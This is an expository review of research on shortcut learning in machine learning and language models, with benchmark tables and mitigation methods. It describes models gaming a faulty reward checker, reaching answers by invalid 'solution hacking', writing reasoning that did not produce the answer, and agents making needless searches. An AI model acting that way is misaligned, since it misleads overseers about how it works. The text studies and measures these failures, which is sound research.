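A language model can pick up a shortcut from the labelled examples in its prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* with GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and the researchers added the sentence "This is a shortcut" to those with one label, then to test reviews with the other label. On film reviews, the accuracy of the largest OPT model tested, with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. In a test with eight examples per prompt, adding the sentence to just one of them caused a large drop.

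Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On the same film reviews, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model lost 22 points of accuracy and the 13-billion-parameter model lost 34. On product reviews, the smaller model lost 50 points and the larger one 35. The smallest GPT-2 model lost little on film reviews because its accuracy was already close to chance.

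Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested prompted models on HANS and several other datasets. The table shows the percentage of HANS conflict examples that five of the models got right, first without demonstrations and then with three from MultiNLI.

| Model | Overlap, none | Subsequence, none | Constituent, none | Overlap, three | Subsequence, three | Constituent, three |
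|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 92.9 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 75.3 | 59.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 48.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 did far better than fine-tuned BERT, which scored at most 16% on any of these kinds of example. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, but their table shows no steady trend. The largest Llama 2 model did better than the smallest without demonstrations. With demonstrations it did far worse, answering "entailment" almost every time. Giving it demonstrations and also asking it to reason step by step raised its scores to 66%, 54% and 38%. The same request did not consistently help GPT-4.

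In another test, Yuan and colleagues added a true statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, a drop they attribute to a shortcut based on negation. This is weaker evidence than the HANS results because the premise does not mention colours, so a strict reader might reasonably change the answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

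### Everyday questions in 2026

Those models are several generations old, and the best current ones do much better on questions designed to catch them out. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The site used to state that these people outperformed every model, including the best at the time, Claude Fable, at 81.9%, but the SimpleBench team has since crossed out that claim.

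Models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

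Inconsistency alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. A model that gets 97% of its answers right and makes errors at random would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Random errors could therefore account for much of the gap among the best models. A model that followed a shortcut might be very consistent, giving the same wrong answer every time. To detect a shortcut, Kelly and colleagues would have to vary a suspected cue and check whether the errors change with it.

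Other tests using questions about images give more direct evidence of shortcuts. Frontier models can answer many such questions without the image, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that even the best of 15 vision-language models often relied on spurious correlations.

### Post-training on planted cues

Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the data for this stage. They used three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three training methods:

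- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
- **Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO)** uses single answers marked as good or bad.

The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test questions. In each cell, the first number is for 10% of the data and the second for 90%.

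| Planted pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Document questions: always from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Document questions: always contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Maths: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
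| Maths: always contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |

The "no answer" pattern reduced performance the most, and larger models were not reliably more resistant to it. After supervised fine-tuning on the 90% version, the largest model scored 7.0% and the smallest 12.2%, but with the two preference methods, the largest model was the least affected.

Many of the scores barely changed, but the models may still have learned the patterns. The planted words were common ones such as "the" and "number", so a model that had learned to include them could do so in a correct answer without lowering its score. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions, not on conflict examples, so their results show which patterns hurt ordinary performance but not how many the models learned.

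### Needless searches

Some shortcuts affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. They used 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually need code. The agent received a reward for each correct final answer.

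In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then gave the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows search rates on DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
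|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label naming a web index as the source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| An instruction to put the final answer in tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Tests that score only the final answer could easily miss this, because an agent can make a useless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it.

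Cues related to code had no such effect. Yang and colleagues added these to the maths problems instead, using the tag "CODE", a header from a programming notebook and the first line of a Python script. On factual questions from the same source as the training data, the tag and the header changed the rate of Python calls by less than one point. The script line raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 4.1 points in an agent trained without any cue.

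Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They also swapped the cues to test whether a cue's meaning matters. Search-related cues on maths problems still produced no shortcut. Code-related cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the agent associated a cue with searching mainly when its meaning already suggested searching.

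The correlation also had to be strong. The answer-tag instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by at least 11.7 points when 80% or more of the training examples containing it were factual questions, but by at most 2.1 points when 70% or less were.

The paired tests are good evidence that the cues caused the searches. The explanation based on competence is less certain, because the factual and maths tasks differ in many other ways. The experiments also used only one small model, with one 30-step training run for each condition. In another experiment, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary call. This penalty almost eliminated needless searches without lowering accuracy, but it requires a judge that can recognise them.

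### Reasoning written after the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not have produced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes frontier models that reached correct answers on science benchmarks through invalid shortcuts, which it calls solution hacking. Countermeasures inspired by expert advice lowered the models' reported accuracy to varying degrees, so part of their original scores did not reflect the reasoning the benchmarks were meant to test.

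In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) reproduced a simple version of this problem. They trained small networks on arithmetic problems with one intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some training examples, they replaced the first number of the intermediate step with a random one but kept the original final answer.

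They then altered the middle step at test time. If a network uses that step, its final answer should change too. When few of the training examples had a corrupted step, the answers did change. Above a critical level of corruption, the answers hardly changed, because the networks had learned to calculate them directly from the original sum, even though they still wrote the middle step.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts in language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They created three kinds of shortcut for maths problems:

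- **An open hint.** The prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number.
- **A hidden hint.** The correct answer appears as the question's index number, and the model goes through reinforcement learning on questions with this pattern.
- **A faulty reward.** During reinforcement learning, the program that checks answers also accepts any number divisible by 5.

For the hints, they counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the faulty reward, they counted answers that passed the faulty check but failed a correct one.

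Their detection method looks for early commitment to an answer. After each step of the written reasoning, it interrupts the model and makes it start its final answer. It then measures the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word or number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. If ten answers are equally likely, H is 2.30. If one answer has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, H is 0.13. A low entropy near the start means one answer already has most of the probability before the model has worked through the problem. The method combines the measurements from all the steps into one score, and a high score suggests a shortcut.

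With Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, this score had an AUC of 0.78 for open hints, 0.87 for hidden hints and above 0.9 for the faulty reward. It was less reliable on programming questions, where the AUC for open hints was 0.64. Having GPT-4o read the reasoning worked worse, with an F1 score of 0.38 for hidden hints in programming questions, compared with 0.75 for the entropy method.

A model may be confident early simply because a question is easy for it. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths problems, so their results do not show how many false alarms the method would raise on easy ones. They also set its threshold using examples of known shortcuts, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

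### Reward models

A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for answers A and B, the standard model of the probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices that people made. The loss is the same logistic loss as in the two-weight model, with the difference between the scores as the margin, so a reward model can learn shortcuts for the same reasons as any other classifier. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats the problem as shortcut learning.

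Length is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. People may prefer longer answers because they often contain more information, and a reward model can then learn to reward length itself. Suppose it adds 0.01 points for every word. Adding 300 words of padding would raise an answer's score by 3 points, and the reward model would give the padded version a 95% chance of being preferred to the original. A language model trained to maximise the reward will tend to produce padded answers, even if the preference data contains few of them. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on preferences sometimes taught models only to write longer responses.

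Zhang and colleagues tested whether two leading reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series could recognise shortcut reasoning. Half the responses in their test set were correct and half were incorrect, and half of each group had been reached with a hint. Among the maths responses the reward models accepted, the share that were correct was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share reached without a hint. For programming, the difference was 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour plausible shortcut reasoning.

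The gap does not establish that the reward models prefer shortcuts. Half of the correct responses relied on a hint, so a judge that accepted all the correct responses and no others would show a gap of 50 points (100% correct, 50% free of hints) without preferring shortcuts. The reward models also saw only the finished text, which may contain no sign of how the model reached its answer. Adding a warning to responses flagged by the entropy method led the reward models to accept a larger share of responses reached without a hint, while the accuracy of the accepted responses held steady.

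## How far do changes to data and training help?

The main methods for making a model rely less on a known shortcut differ in what researchers have to know before using them. The validation set in the table is a group of examples that developers hold back to choose settings, such as how long to train.

| Method | What it changes | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | The loss | A group label for every training example |
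| Just Train Twice (JTT) | The weight of each example | Group labels for a small validation set |
| Counterfactually augmented data | The training data | Edited examples |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | The network's last layer | A small dataset with balanced groups |

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for little among 4,795 images. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, instead minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

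min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. In the earlier Waterbirds table, this objective favours the bird rule over the background rule, even though the bird rule has a higher average error.

The new objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can memorise the training set and bring every group's training loss close to zero, including the worst group's. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%.

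Group DRO did much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit every example. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% for ordinary training stopped equally early. Average accuracy fell by no more than three points. A strong penalty on large weights also helped group DRO on the two image datasets. The same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training, because a network that can no longer memorise the conflict examples gets them wrong.

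### Errors in place of group labels

Labelling the group of every training example can be very expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids this by training a first model normally, then training a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. If the first model follows the background rule exactly, it misclassifies the 240 conflict examples and no others.

However, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that JTT's first stage can fail if the model overfits. For example, after one pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds network was right on only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group, so JTT would have found nearly all the images in that group. After 300 passes, the network made no training errors, which would have left JTT with nothing to reweight.

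### Adding edited examples

Small edits like those used to test models in contrast sets can also serve as training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to change the correct label. When the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with two different labels, so its wording no longer predicts the label. The SNLI test accuracy of a model given only the hypothesis fell from 69% to 44% after retraining on the original and edited pairs.

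The table shows the accuracy of models that received both sentences.

| Training data | Original test pairs | Edited test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the small mixed dataset gave slightly higher accuracy on the edited pairs than training on 500,000 ordinary examples. But the same editing process produced both the edited training pairs and the edited test pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits. The mixed data also gave lower accuracy on the original pairs than the same number of unedited pairs did.

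Edits can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only some of the features that determine the label. Suppose they turn positive film reviews into negative ones by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", but leave "I have seen it four times" in place. That sentence now appears equally often with both labels, so it looks uninformative, although it is good evidence that the reviewer liked the film.

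### What retraining the last layer reveals

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found strong evidence that networks that fail on waterbirds on land have learned to recognise the bird but give the background more weight. They trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset and tested them on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

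| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without conflict examples could classify the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers also found that a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, so a misleading background could outweigh a bird that the network had recognised.

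Deep feature reweighting uses this by keeping the trained network but replacing its last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction, with one trained on data where the groups are equally common. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

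| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had good bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that paired a simple shortcut, a handwritten digit, with a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a simple classifier could still accurately recover the intended feature from the network's internal features. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier could do this for some pictures but not for the hardest ones, photographs of cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues'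 networks, which relied entirely on the simplest feature, may therefore have represented some features they did not use.

Retraining just the last layer of a network corrects only part of its reliance on shortcuts. Doing this with pictures whose textures had been altered raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network on such pictures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that a classifier using features from every layer does better on the worst-performing group.

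### A test with scarce data

These benchmarks make the task easier because their validation sets contain plenty of conflict examples. In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five methods under harder conditions. They built small datasets of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. Each group of conflict examples had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They also used a real medical dataset of 1,507 ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size is a shortcut for its stage of growth.

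Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the model's behaviour:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates slightly altered images that change the model's answer. A teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

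The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on large test sets (a smaller one for the follicles). For these results, all methods except CFKD received correct group labels.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
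| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (the hospital's colour cast) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicle stage (follicle size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD performed best overall, with the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine cases. The nine include four further versions of these datasets in which only one group was rare. CFKD failed on one version of the cancer data, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

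The comparison does not show which method is best in general. CFKD's teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. On most of the datasets it had only 32 images, and the network usually already classified all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 372 images, it did best.

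Choosing settings was unreliable because, with two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that guesses on conflict examples will get all four right one time in 16, so a search through 100 settings could easily produce several models that look perfect by luck. When P-ClArC corrected one version of the blond-hair model, the validation score was highest with the correction at layer 1, but the test score was highest at layer 6. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it has fewer settings to choose. Ignoring the groups when choosing settings would have been worse still, since the uncorrected model for squares scored 97.5% on its validation set.

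Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and even those took a lot of manual work. For smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one group of conflict examples, but only 6 of them belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. The study used one network design and two-class image tasks with a single intended shortcut, so other settings could produce a different ranking.

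### When ordinary training does as well

Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmark studies with mixed results. In some, ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, found both outcomes in language tasks. The table compares average accuracy on challenge sets such as HANS and PAWS, on stress tests that alter sentences in other ways, and on Amazon reviews, scored by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

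| Method | Challenge sets | Stress tests | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.7% | 63.1% | 53.8% |
| JTT | 62.2% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| DFR | 62.8% | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Group DRO | 63.2% | 64.7% | 53.3% |
| InterpoLL | 67.1% | 68.9% | 55.2% |

The three established methods gained about 12 points on the challenge sets, less than two on the stress tests and nothing on the reviews. They seem to help mainly against the shortcut they target. InterpoLL, proposed by Korakakis and colleagues, did better on all three kinds of test. It uses a small model's errors to find likely conflict examples, then mixes their internal features into those of ordinary examples with the same label.

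Combining remedies can also help. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to separate information about the disease from information about a confounder, such as the patient's sex. Combining this with balanced data reduced shortcut learning more than balancing alone, but it requires labels for the confounder.

### More than one shortcut

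Most of these experiments involve one known shortcut, while real images often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model classifies cars as urban or country types. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label 95% of the time. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

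They also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all the validation pictures lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 percentage points for this network and by 52 for one trained on altered textures. Training against texture bias had apparently made the second network rely more on the watermark to identify cartons, although its overall accuracy fell less than the standard network's.

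*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a model can get worse on one group even if it does not rely more on the remaining shortcut. In the paper's linear model, a feature that matches the label with probability u adds log(u/(1 − u)) to the score for the correct answer, or subtracts it when the feature is misleading. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9. Suppose the car itself has a weight of 2.2, the same as a feature that is right 90% of the time. The model is correct when the total is positive.

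| Group | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Usual background, unusual object | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Unusual background, usual object | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Unusual background, unusual object | −3.7 | −0.7 |

After the correction, the model gets cars on unusual backgrounds wrong even when they appear with the usual object. The weight on the background has not changed, but the object no longer offsets it. Alavi proves that the worst group cannot get worse in this model, so a partial remedy is still worthwhile if the worst case matters. Deep networks showed the same pattern.

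Alavi's own method edits examples automatically, for instance by replacing a background, and uses a second model to check whether each edit has preserved the label. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, wrongly accepting one edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, though limiting how closely the trained model fit the data made it more tolerant of such errors.

### Who decides which feature is wrong?

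Methods that need no group labels for training still depend on an assumption about which examples matter. JTT assumes that the first model's errors are conflict examples. If the intended rule were easier to learn than the shortcut, those errors would mostly be difficult or mislabelled examples, and giving them more weight could do harm. Li and colleagues cite a proof that no method can remove shortcuts without such an assumption.

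In the version of Waterbirds with a 100% correlation, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the same images and labels could train either a bird classifier or a habitat classifier. With deep feature reweighting, the balanced dataset determines which one the user gets, because someone has labelled its waterbirds on land as waterbirds. If those labels described the backgrounds instead, the same procedure would train the network to ignore the birds.

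## Does a task description in the prompt make the intended rule clear?

Where the images and labels leave open whether to classify the bird or the background, one sentence can settle it: "Name the bird and ignore the background." Language models accept such a task description in the prompt, with no change to their weights. (A later section covers descriptions used in training.)

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) made an early case for describing the task in the prompt. Instructions can contain examples, so they can convey anything that examples can. They can also explicitly rule things out, which examples do only by implication. Instructions are also short. "Write the fourth word of the following sentence" replaces a dozen examples that each pair a sentence with its fourth word.

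The model they tested, GPT-2, could not follow such instructions. It wrote the correct word 2.0% of the time, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%. Another prompt asked for questions about a news story but ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions. GPT-2 included at least one of these in 49% of its outputs. Models have improved greatly since then, so later experiments address the harder question of whether an instruction can determine which of two rules a model follows when both fit the examples.

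### Two rules that fit the same examples

Earlier experiments with irrelevant and misleading prompts (see the next section) suggested that models make little use of instructions, but the tasks in those experiments were already fairly clear without instructions. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, therefore built AmbiBench, in which the examples alone don't show which task is intended. Every sentence has two features, and either one could determine whether its label is X or Y. There are three pairs of features, and each feature defines one task, which makes six tasks.

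| Example sentence | One possible rule | The other possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | Animal or human | Outdoors or indoors |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | "She" or "he" | Religious or secular leader |
| Serena Williams is not in the theatre | Proper or common noun | Negated or not |

In the main test, a prompt contains one labelled sentence from each class, and the sentences differ in both subject and location. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. The model then has to label "The hiker is in the meadow". In this conflict example, the answer is Y if the rule concerns animals and X if it concerns outdoor locations. An informative instruction names the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise". A redacted version replaces the feature's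 name with "category withheld".

Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. They also recruited 84 people, who answered one prompt each. With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when nothing identifies the rule. However, people were always right on negation, perhaps because a negation stands out to human readers.

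With the informative instruction, people got perfect scores on five of the six tasks. Two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and smaller models trained with human feedback, so neither size nor this training was enough alone. The human scores are only a rough basis for comparison, because just 33 people saw the informative instruction, five or six per task.

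More examples can make the intended rule clear without an instruction if the two features vary independently. Each example after the first then has a one in two chance of ruling out one of the two rules, so the chance that both still fit after k examples is (1/2)^(k−1), or about 6% after five. In a test with up to 20 examples and a redacted instruction, text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which answers correctly as soon as only one rule fits the examples.

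The original GPT-3 caught up with text-davinci-002 on two of the tasks after fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous prompts from the other four. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. Models can therefore learn a general ability to resolve ambiguity, but only from ambiguous data. After 20 examples, the two best models classified the sentences well but often could not name the withheld category.

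Ambiguous examples still reduce the accuracy of recent models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models with two to eight demonstrations of tasks such as matching a company to a person. Accuracy was lower when the demonstrations did not show which relationship was meant, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

### Instructions against a strong preference

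The AmbiBench sentences come from templates, and models have little reason to favour one of the two features, unlike in real tasks. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used existing datasets in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave GPT-3 models 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, all the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews, and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

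Without any instruction, both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 strongly favoured sentiment over features such as punctuation or the word "food". On NLI and yes-or-no reading questions, the original model tended to follow superficial features, while text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature.

Si and colleagues then added an instruction to use a particular feature. When the instruction named the dataset's usual feature, text-davinci-002 followed that feature in 71.3% of the conflict examples, up from 59.1%. This average excludes sentiment, where there was almost no room for improvement. The original GPT-3's rate rose only from 39.5% to 41.1%. When the instruction named the other feature, text-davinci-002's rate of following it rose from 30.5% to 54.7%, barely more than an even split between the two features.

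These averages combine very different results. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed a requested feature on MultiNLI instead of the entailment relation. For the last column, Si and colleagues gave no instruction but replaced half of the demonstrations with ones consistent only with the requested feature.

| Requested feature | Ambiguous demonstrations only | With an instruction | With clear demonstrations |
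|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 39.5% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 34.7% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 27.3% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

For negation, one sentence of instruction had a far larger effect than eight clear demonstrations. For length and word overlap, the instruction had little effect or made results slightly worse. A designer who wants a model to ignore word overlap may not mind that text-davinci-002 did not follow it even when instructed to. The original GPT-3 is more worrying because it followed overlap 69.5% of the time without being instructed to, and it hardly responded to instructions in either direction.

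Other changes to the prompt sometimes worked better. Adding a stock explanation to each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1", raised text-davinci-002's use of the less usual features by 33.8 points on average, compared with 24.2 for an instruction. But no change to the prompt reliably overcame a strong bias towards another feature. Both models date from 2022 or earlier, and current models may be easier to redirect.

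### A warning that names no shortcut

Si and colleagues' instructions name the feature to use. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut a model might take can give only a general warning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested such a warning on questions about images. The researchers built the benchmark from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
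2. It then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain. Human reviewers kept 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. If the question was about the weather, for example, the pictures might show a sunny scene with or without an umbrella.
4. The researchers kept 124 questions where the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models.

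On the original images for these questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores on the original images are partly due to how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, which had already answered all of these questions incorrectly.

The warning states that the image may contain spurious features and includes an instruction to describe them first, then answer without relying on them. The table compares it with a direct question and a request to reason step by step.

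| Model and prompt | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, direct | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
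| Qwen2.5 7B, direct | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

GPT-4o gained almost 26 points on the original images and lost about two on ordinary questions. Some of that gain probably comes from how the questions were selected, since any new prompt gives a model another chance at questions it once got wrong. But the warning clearly helped, because the other two models gained about 14 points and all three gained at least 15 on the generated images. Even with the warning, GPT-4o scored only about as well as it would have by guessing.

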